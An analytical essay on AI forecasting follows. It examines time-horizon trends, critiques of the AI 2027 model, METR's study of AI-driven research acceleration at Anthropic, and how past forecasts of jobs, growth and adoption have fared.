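The table assumes a constant doubling time. The authors of AI 2027 also gave a lot of weight to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes $D$ months and each later one is 10% shorter, then $n$ doublings take

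$$T_n = D\,\frac{1-0.9^n}{0.1}$$

This makes only a modest difference for month-long tasks. With $D$ at 4.3 months, the 5.75 doublings from May 2026 take about 20 months instead of 25. But $T_n$ never exceeds $10D$, however large $n$ gets, so the horizon becomes infinite after 43 months. The horizon reaches about 80,000 hours, one person's whole career, after 34 months on this curve and 63 on the ordinary exponential.

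An infinite horizon only means that an AI can do tasks of any length at least as reliably as the people it is compared with. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if AI ever gets to that point, the trend must at some stage become steeper than exponential. Later doublings may also require fewer new abilities, since someone who can run a two-year project can probably run a four-year one. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), thought this made slightly faster-than-exponential growth plausible over the following two years. He also doubted that horizons would mean much beyond one month at 80% reliability.

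These are reasons to expect the curve to steepen eventually, but they don't show that the steepening has already begun or that 10% per doubling is the right amount.

In June 2025 a blogger known as titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 timeline model that focused on this curve. AI 2027 had offered little argument for the curve's form and had not fitted its parameters to data, and titotal found that it fit METR's earlier measurements poorly when extended into the past. titotal also complained that the forecast hardly depended on how capable AI already was.

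This is because the formula makes the horizon infinite $10D$ after the start, whatever the starting horizon. If the best AI in May 2026 had managed only 11-second tasks instead of 3.1-hour ones, with the same doubling time, the horizon would still become infinite on the same day. AI would reach month-long tasks only 15 months later, despite starting from a horizon a thousand times shorter. On an ordinary exponential, the delay would be 43 months.

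Replying for AI 2027, Lifland accepted some of the errors and corrected the model. He defended the steeper curve on the grounds that an AI that can do everything people can must have an unlimited horizon. His argument answers the general objection to a steepening curve, but not the objection to the curve's parameters, which nobody could have measured in 2025. AI 2027 relied on judgment as well as the model, so the model's errors weaken the support for its dates but don't settle whether the dates were wrong.

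### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Doubling times have become shorter since 2025. This could mean that the curve is steepening or that the trend switched once to a faster steady pace, and the two would look much the same for a while. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared such explanations on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

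Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to each measure. The slowest-growing was a straight line, which for the logarithm of a time horizon means a constant doubling time. The fastest-growing was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI fitted each curve only to data up to a cutoff and compared the curve's predictions with the next six months of data. It then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test.

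Three of the four measures had accelerated. The best predictions for those three came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that AI companies haven't focused on in training. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it was a weak test of acceleration.

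The result slightly favors one change of pace over continuous steepening. On individual measures, several of the steeper curves predicted about as well as the two straight lines, but they lead to very different dates. The two lines give dates like those in the table above, while a hyperbola reaches an infinite horizon at a fixed future date.

All three measures that sped up consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR's November update fits this pattern. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It also reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been cautious about AI benchmarks, was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks.

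### The authors change their dates

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model that titotal had criticized. The new *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had. Much of the delay came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Only some of it came from what AI had failed to do that year.

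By August 2026 their dates were slightly earlier again, and they had added two ways of forecasting an automated coder that didn't depend on time horizons. One used revenue, and the other, which they preferred, used coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. They assumed the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals, so an uplift of 1.5 becomes 2, then 3, then 5, then 9. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, then gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

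Less than three months later, all of them expected one in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues say the biggest reason was a METR study of Anthropic, published on November 5.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on benchmarks, computation and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

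The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

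When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or the company may have progressed slowly before late 2025. Either would make the later rise look larger than it was, which would be a reason to trust the 1.9 less. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do, which would be a reason to trust it more.

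According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, newer unreleased models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. Someone looking only at public models could still argue this. Including the unreleased models also raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR then had to judge how much of the acceleration AI had caused. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as a cause, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Outsiders can't check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping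 competitors.

The twofold figure depends little on employees' estimates of their own productivity, since those estimates don't affect benchmark scores. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. Staff interviews may have mattered more for the 80% figure, but the redactions make it impossible to tell how much.

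METR had good reason to be wary of such reports. In May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. In METR's own 2025 trial, listed on its research page, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

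### What twice as fast means for researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that the staff's answers may not be far off. AI capabilities grow through both better algorithms and more computation for training. If the two normally contribute equally and computation keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the overall pace requires tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, since $3 + 1$ is twice $1 + 1$. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.

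Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which the pace of algorithmic progress depends equally on labor $L$ and experiment computation $C$:

$$\text{pace} \propto \sqrt{L \times C}$$

If $C$ stays on its old path, a pace two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labor. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the labor speed-up must now be about tenfold, which she notes is close to the 12-fold average from the staff polls.

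The tenfold figure depends heavily on the square root, which makes the match less impressive. If labor has an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the required speed-up is only about 2.7 to 4.8 times before allowing for harder ideas. In METR's early 2026 survey, 349 technical workers reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2. They had weaker models than Anthropic's staff did in October, so the two surveys don't contradict each other. But nobody has measured a tenfold gain directly.

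The gain from AI has also become harder to measure. When METR tried to repeat its 2025 trial, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR (2026) therefore considers its newer estimate a likely lower bound.

A more recent pilot avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers with a randomly assigned Claude model had up to eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached in about 4.4 hours the result that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This is better evidence than a poll, but it covers only one task with a clear score, and it compares two models rather than AI with no AI.

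### From the speed-up to a date

Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's findings as a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives about the same figure, since $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$. The same calculation with METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 gives a range from 1.2 to 2.4.

In August, even the most aggressive of their forecasts, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November. If the estimate is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15- to 1.3-fold.

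They then made new forecasts in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift reported by staff exponentially | Mid-2028 |
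| Keep only the runs of the existing model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement among these methods is weaker support than agreement among five separate forecasts would be, because nearly all the data came from Anthropic or from METR's study of it. The December 2027 and mid-2028 dates also both assume that staff reported their own speed-up accurately.

Another problem with the filtered model is that it treats METR's estimate as correct and draws its forecast from only the few simulated runs that had reached such a speed-up by November. When a noisy measurement contradicts a model, the measurement may be wrong. Suppose METR would get an estimate this high 80% of the time if the true speed-up were at least 1.7, and 20% of the time if it were lower. Someone who believed the 4% probability of a speed-up that large should then raise it to only about 14%.

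Lifland and colleagues clearly no longer believed the 4%, and spent part of their update looking for what was wrong with the model. That may be sensible, but it means the February date comes from a model they already suspected was wrong. They also found that requiring a speed-up of just 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later, because it ruled out many of the fastest-growing runs.

### Objections to the November forecast

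Karthik Tadepalli wrote a largely favorable explanation of METR's study but later grew uneasy about the conclusions people drew from it. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects most to the 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. METR studied how AI speeds up AI research. People who expect a long wait usually argue that the obstacle comes afterwards, when AI has to learn work that has little data and no automatic way to check results. The study doesn't address that obstacle, so it shouldn't change their minds.

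This barely changes the date for a superhuman AI researcher, but Tadepalli's other objection changes it more. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* computation, but Tadepalli thinks computation for *experiments* is a likely cause of the acceleration. In Cotra's formula, algorithmic progress triples in pace only if $L \times C$ is nine times its usual level. If experiment computation were three times its previous trend, labor would need to be only three times as effective, not nine. AI would then account for much less of the acceleration, and the 1.7 would be too high.

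Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes instead that the growth of computation hasn't sped up. He treats the study as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that. Progress will keep accelerating only if the research effort available grows faster than the effort each new step needs. Suppose one step up in capability doubles the research effort available. If the next step needs three times as much effort as the last, it will take 1.5 times as long. If it needs only 1.5 times as much, it will take three quarters as long, and later steps may come faster still.

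Davidson thinks the study rules out the view that a shortage of computation would make extra labor nearly useless, because more labor had already roughly doubled the pace. But the shortage could still become serious later. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which makes a serious shortage somewhat less likely. There is little evidence either way beyond a year.

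In October, according to METR, Anthropic's models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own, though researchers saw "signs of life". A trend in how much models speed up the people who choose the experiments doesn't tell us when models will replace those people.

Many other people also moved their dates in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects updates from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, among others, and attributes many of the changes to METR's study. When forecasters react to the same study, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the study itself, and most of them will be wrong for the same reason if METR's estimate turns out to be too high.

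### The scenario so far

In early 2026, the AI 2027 team graded the scenario for the first time and estimated that progress was at about 65% of its pace. Later estimates were 70% to 90%. If that range held, the superhuman coder that the scenario placed in March 2027 would arrive between about May 2027 and January 2028. The team had described the scenario as faster than their median forecasts, so progress was more likely than not to fall behind it, and they should have expected a modest shortfall.

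The overall figure of 65% relied heavily on benchmark scores and data center construction, though, and results varied widely between measures. In the same grading, AI's speed-up of research, on which the rest of the scenario depends, was only 17% of its level in the scenario at that point. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Either it rose very quickly in 2026 or at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

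Revenue, which is easier to measure, was about 80% of the scenario's forecast at the first grading and has since overtaken the forecast. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. AI 2027 forecast revenue better than the panels and surveys, which expected far too little.

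OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Todd attributes the rising growth rate to Anthropic's increasing share of the total. Steepening curves in general can mislead forecasters this way, because a total can grow at a rising rate even when none of its parts speeds up. Suppose one company starts with $9 billion in revenue and triples it every year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. Someone who fitted a curve to the total might forecast that the growth rate would keep rising without limit, but it can never exceed tenfold.

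The deadline for the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 13 months away, but the outcome may not show whether the forecast was right. It assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if companies do slow down and no such AI exists by the end of 2027, nobody will be able to say whether the forecast was wrong. The test for a superhuman AI researcher is also hypothetical, because it compares AI researchers alone with human researchers alone, and no company has to choose between them.

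## Forecasts of jobs, growth and adoption

Even an AI that outperformed every human researcher would affect jobs and growth only once people used it or its inventions. Forecasters therefore have to predict both what AI will be able to do and what firms, workers, customers and governments will do with it. Some of the best-known forecasts about work look like failures partly because readers, and sometimes the forecasters themselves, confused the two.

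### The 47% estimate

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation. They began with a workshop at Oxford, where they and other machine learning researchers labeled by hand the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

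Frey and Osborne covered 702 occupations by using nine ratings from a US Department of Labor database of what each job requires, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. An algorithm learned how the ratings related to the 70 labels, then gave every occupation a probability of being automatable. They classed occupations above 70% as high risk and counted the people who worked in them in 2010.

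Trained on half of the labeled occupations and tested on the other half, the algorithm scored nearly 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right. If the workshop participants misjudged what computers would be able to do, the algorithm learned the same mistake.

Each probability measures confidence that machines could do a job, not the chance that the job will disappear, and the method produces no dates. The paper makes "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated" and leaves out wages, equipment prices, regulation and public resistance.

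Many readers still took the 47% estimate as a forecast of job losses by a particular date. A New Statesman article put the losses in the 2030s. *Oops* (2022), from the technology think tank ITIF, treated the estimate as a prediction that 47% of jobs would disappear within 20 years, and found a correlation of only 0.26 between the risk scores and actual job losses up to 2021.

Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, replied that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and had said nothing about pace, which isn't quite right. Their original paper describes the high-risk jobs as ones that machines could take over "perhaps over the next decade or two", and suggests reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline". ITIF was wrong to treat this as a forecast of job losses, but the paper did give a loose date, somewhere between 2023 and 2033, for when machines would be able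 to do these jobs.

The headline number also depends on the 70% cutoff. Osborne and Frey discuss an OECD study that put only 14% of jobs above it, but a further 32% between 50% and 70%. With a cutoff of 50%, the OECD figure would have been 46%. (A lower cutoff would have raised Frey and Osborne's figure too.)

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared the risk scores with changes in US employment from 2019 to 2024 for about 70 occupations. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk occupations and 6% in the moderate-risk ones, and both groups did worse than the low-risk one. The number of telemarketers fell by 51%, but the number of fashion and other models rose by 131%. Each occupation counts equally in the average, so without fashion and other models, the average fall in the high-risk group would also have been about 6%. The period includes the pandemic,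 so it is hard to say how much of any change was due to automation.

Newer rankings, which score jobs by their exposure to language models, have done no better. Levanon notes that one rated managers, analysts and lawyers among the most at risk. But in the 2025 US data, clerical and sales jobs fell sharply while much professional and managerial employment grew faster. One ranking had a correlation of +0.28 with job growth, meaning that the jobs it scored as more exposed tended to grow more. Frey and Osborne's forecast fits these losses better, since they put most office support at high risk and most management at low risk. However, they also considered mathematicians and engineers fairly safe because the work is creative, and AI has since made some of its fastest progress in mathematics and programming.

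### Radiologists and driverless cars

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though Inside Story quotes him as adding that "it might be ten years", a deadline that has now arrived.

Radiologists are doing well. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016. One employer may not be typical, but CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a government projection that radiology employment will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to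 Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

Gans, an economist who was at the conference, separates Hinton's prediction about AI from his advice about training. Employment figures show the advice was bad for anyone who followed it in 2016, but they don't show whether AI reads scans better than people. Radiologists have adopted AI widely, and most of the AI medical devices that US regulators have authorized are for radiology. Hinton now says he focused too narrowly on image analysis and misjudged the speed of change, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He thinks AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate instead of replacing them.

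Greater efficiency need not reduce employment if demand grows. If AI cut the time per scan by a third and the number of scans rose by half, hospitals would need the same number of radiologists. Radiologists told CNN that an aging population and greater use of imaging in diagnosis were probably increasing demand for their work.

Driverless-car companies set clearer deadlines. In 2016 Ford promised a ride service by 2021 using cars without steering wheels or pedals. Its self-driving partner, Argo AI, shut down in 2022. In 2018 Waymo, a sister company of Google, announced plans for up to 20,000 new cars that could provide a million trips a day in the early 2020s. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but Tesla opened its first public service in June 2025, in one city, with a small fleet and an employee in each car.

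Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so cars could drive themselves in one favorable place roughly when the industry had expected. By February 2026 the company was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas, or about 57,000 a day. This was about 6% of the million daily rides it had once envisioned.

This was partly a failure to forecast capability, since driving in Phoenix is much easier than driving everywhere. But expansion also requires getting cars, testing them locally and obtaining permission from regulators, and progress in AI speeds up only some of these steps.

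### What economists expect from faster AI

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to forecast the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. This separates their views about how fast AI will progress from their views about its economic effects. The Forecasting Research Institute worked on the study with economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average.

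Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues weighted their answers by experience and region. Only two of these 69 economists came from the study's group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates.

The three scenarios for 2030 resemble those the institute uses with its standing panel. Under slow progress, AI can do half of day-long freelance programming jobs. Under moderate progress, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. Under rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely firms use it.

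| Economists' forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of the scenario | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | – |
| GDP growth per year, 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Growth in output per hour, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Work hours assisted by AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |

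All rows except the first show medians. Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was about 62% in early 2026. The 57.0% figure comes from HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall under rapid progress, about 10 million jobs, to AI.

If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects economic growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. The median forecast is 4.0% among superforecasters, 4.5% among the public and 5.3% among AI specialists. At 3.5% a year, an economy doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. These would be large changes, but far from an industrial revolution. No group's median came near the growth of around 30% a year that some researchers have discussed.

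The economists are uncertain about growth under rapid progress, though. For the late 2040s, their median 10th percentile forecast was 1% and their median 90th percentile forecast was 7%.

The table also shows why the economists' growth forecasts are ordinary. Weighted by the chance of each scenario, the three growth rates average about 2.5%, the same as the economists' overall median. Even if they were certain of rapid AI progress, their median would rise only to 3.3%, so persuading them that AI will improve faster wouldn't make them expect explosive growth.

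Karger and colleagues measured this by splitting the variance of the forecasts, much as the standing panel's organizers had done. Here, one part is the variance that would remain if everyone knew how fast AI would progress, and the other comes from uncertainty about that pace. They then divided each part into individual economists' uncertainty and disagreement between economists.

| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2025–29 | Participation, 2050 |
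|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the economy, given AI's pace | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy, given AI's pace | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Uncertainty about AI's pace | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about AI's pace | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about what AI will do to the economy, not how fast it will improve. Forecasts by the institute's standing panel in February 2026 provide some support for this. Panel members thought rapid progress was more likely than the study's participants had, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

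The result for 2050 is ambiguous because the scenarios specify AI's abilities only in 2030. Two economists who agree about 2030 but expect very different AI in 2045 will give different forecasts for 2050, and the calculation counts this as disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people could also imagine different kinds of AI under the same label. They add that displaying historical data prominently in the survey may have drawn answers towards past values.

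The forecasts for 2025–29 have a different problem because most of those years come before the AI described in the rapid scenario would exist. Even someone who expected that AI to transform the economy might forecast only modest growth for that period.

### The forecasts against 2026

The share of work done with AI has grown faster than most people expected. On the institute's standing panel, the median expert forecast that generative AI would assist 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*. The share was already about 4.1% in November 2024, so the forecast for 2025 implied no growth. Todd puts the measured share at 5.7% at the end of 2025.

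To reach 18% by the end of 2030, the share would have to grow by about 26% a year from the end of 2025. It grew by 39% in the 13 months before that, so the panel's forecast looks reachable. If the share instead keeps rising by 1.5 percentage points a year, as it did over those months, it will reach only about 13%. The economists' forecast of 10.1% looks too low in both cases.

FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), a survey series from the St. Louis Fed, tracks the time AI saves workers rather than the time they spend using it. The share of all work hours saved rose from 1.6% in early 2025 to 2.2% a year later. If workers had spent all of the additional time saved on equally valuable work, output per hour would have grown by about half a percentage point. But they may not have, and the figures rely on people's own estimates.

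A gain of that size would be hard to see in national statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, near the low end of annual growth rates over the past two years. This is close to the 2.0% a year that economists expected under slow AI progress. Yet METR's latest results suggest that AI can finish about half of the test tasks that take a person a working week, so in programming it may already have passed the slow scenario's level for 2030. So far, forecasts of modest economic effects have been more accurate than forecasts of modest AI capability.

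Total output has grown faster. Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) links an upward revision partly to business investment in AI. One quarter can't test a five-year average of 2.5%, and building data centers adds to GDP even if nobody uses them productively. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that the construction has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. He calls the evidence of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large".

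Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. By comparison, Broady and colleagues cite 83,387 announced US job cuts from all causes in April 2026. Goldman Sachs also estimates that data centers have raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend, so building AI may so far have added more jobs than companies say they have cut because of it.

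Layoffs attributed to AI can overstate or understate its effect on jobs. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while those that stop hiring graduates because of AI reduce employment without any layoffs.

The best-known warning about those graduates came from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Neither had happened after one year, and the five-year period ends in May 2030. To reach even 10%, unemployment would have to rise by six percentage points in the remaining three and a half years. The AI specialists in the economists' study expected unemployment of only 8% in 2050 under rapid progress. Amodei said "could" and gave no probability, so no one can calculate a Brier score for his warning.

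Evidence on whether AI has reduced employment among young workers is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a US study which found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Danish data show similar falls, but they had little to do with whether a firm had adopted AI, so something else may have caused them. Even if AI caused the whole US decline, that decline is much smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level jobs.

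### Bottlenecks between ability and effect

A large gain in one task can lead to only a small gain in output, as in software development. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

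A release also requires people to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. Suppose writing code takes a share $c$ of the total work and AI makes it $k$ times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases is then multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/k}$$

A 180% increase in coding speed means $k$ is 2.8. Releases then rise by 30% if writing code is about 36% of the work. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, releases would rise by only 56%. This is simplified, since 180% was the largest effect and more code doesn't always mean faster coding. But it shows why a much better coding model may barely change how much software reaches customers.

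Review is one likely bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. AI can therefore help people produce more code without an obvious loss of quality, but someone still has to review it.

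AI can suggest an experiment in seconds, but running it may still take months. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with 25% who said it had shrunk.

Adoption is slow even where AI can already help. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but in most of those, fewer than half do. Measures of how much AI could help with a job explain only about half of the variation in who uses it. Some people use it for many more tasks than others who do similar work, so what AI can do isn't the only limit on adoption.

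Firms also have to pay for new systems, retrain staff and reorganize work, which may not be worthwhile where labor is cheap. Regulators and professions can delay adoption further. Frey and Osborne cite the British government, which scrapped a £12.7 billion project for electronic patient records in 2011 after doctors resisted it.

### Whether large effects could arrive late and then quickly

People who expect a fast transition can reply that small effects today are not evidence of small effects later. Under the formula for software releases, output rises by 56% if AI does 36% of the work instantly, but tenfold if it does 90% and a hundredfold if it does 99%. Progress may therefore seem to have little effect for years, until AI also takes over reviewing and testing.

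Bank tellers are a common historical example of how automation affects jobs. Futurum's *AI Isn't Coming for Your Job Yet* (2026) notes that US teller employment grew for decades after cash machines arrived, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more. Employment fell only after mobile banking replaced much more of what a branch does, so a forecast made 20 years after cash machines arrived that teller jobs were safe would have been wrong.

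But this is better evidence for delayed effects than for quick ones. Farming changed far more than banking did, but the change took most of a century. Osborne and Frey point out that farming's share of US employment fell from over 40% in 1900 to under 2% today. AI might spread faster because firms can install software without waiting for new machinery. That advantage is smaller for work that needs robots, and firms would still need permission, trust and customers.

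The economists most often explained their modest forecasts by pointing to such delays. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. This is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030, but a weaker reason to expect only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s under rapid progress, because by then firms would have had more than 15 years to adopt AI that surpasses people at most tasks.

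## What the cases show about calibration and a fast transition

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's abilities and sales, but people who predicted quick effects on jobs or transport have mostly expected too much.

| What people forecast | Usual error | Exceptions and details |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too low | One-year forecasts for 2025 were close on two of five benchmarks and too high on one |
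| Mathematics | Much too low | Herbert Simon was decades too early in 1957 |
| AI companies' revenue | Too low | Benjamin Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 may be too high |
| Deployment | Mixed | Driverless cars spread years later than companies promised, but workers took up AI faster than most forecasters expected |
| Employment | Warnings of large losses look too high so far | Most forecasters expected little change and have been right |
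| Economic growth | Little error so far | Few of these forecasts have come due |

Revenue doesn't fit a simple division between AI's abilities and its social effects. It depends on customers, yet forecasters underestimated it, as they did benchmark scores. Even AI 2027, an unusually aggressive scenario, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd. One likely reason is that customers only have to decide to buy AI to generate revenue, but they also have to reorganize work around it before it changes output or employment.

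Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. That could explain why their errors were large, but not why they forecast too little revenue and too much public concern. Forecasters who were right about growth and jobs deserve only modest credit, since anyone who assumed no change would have been right too.

### Many misses with one cause

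The first three rows of the table cover dozens of separate questions, and most of the wrong forecasts were too cautious about AI. One burst of progress probably caused most of those errors, so they are weaker evidence that forecasters are generally too cautious than the same number of independent errors would be.

The 2022 tournament shows how much this matters. On the four AI outcomes that the Forecasting Research Institute highlighted, the ratios of the specialists' probabilities to the superforecasters' were 2.30 for MATH, 3.47 for MMLU, 2.16 for QuALITY and 3.74 for the Mathematical Olympiad. If the outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply:

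$$2.30 \times 3.47 \times 2.16 \times 3.74 \approx 65$$

Someone who started with no opinion about which group understood AI better should then be more than 98% sure that it was the specialists.

Now suppose that the only uncertainty in 2022 was whether language models would improve quickly, and that all four results followed from it. The four outcomes then count as a single event. The specialists' probabilities were typically 2.8 times as high (the geometric mean of the four ratios), so the evidence is only about 3 to 1, and the same person should be about 74% sure.

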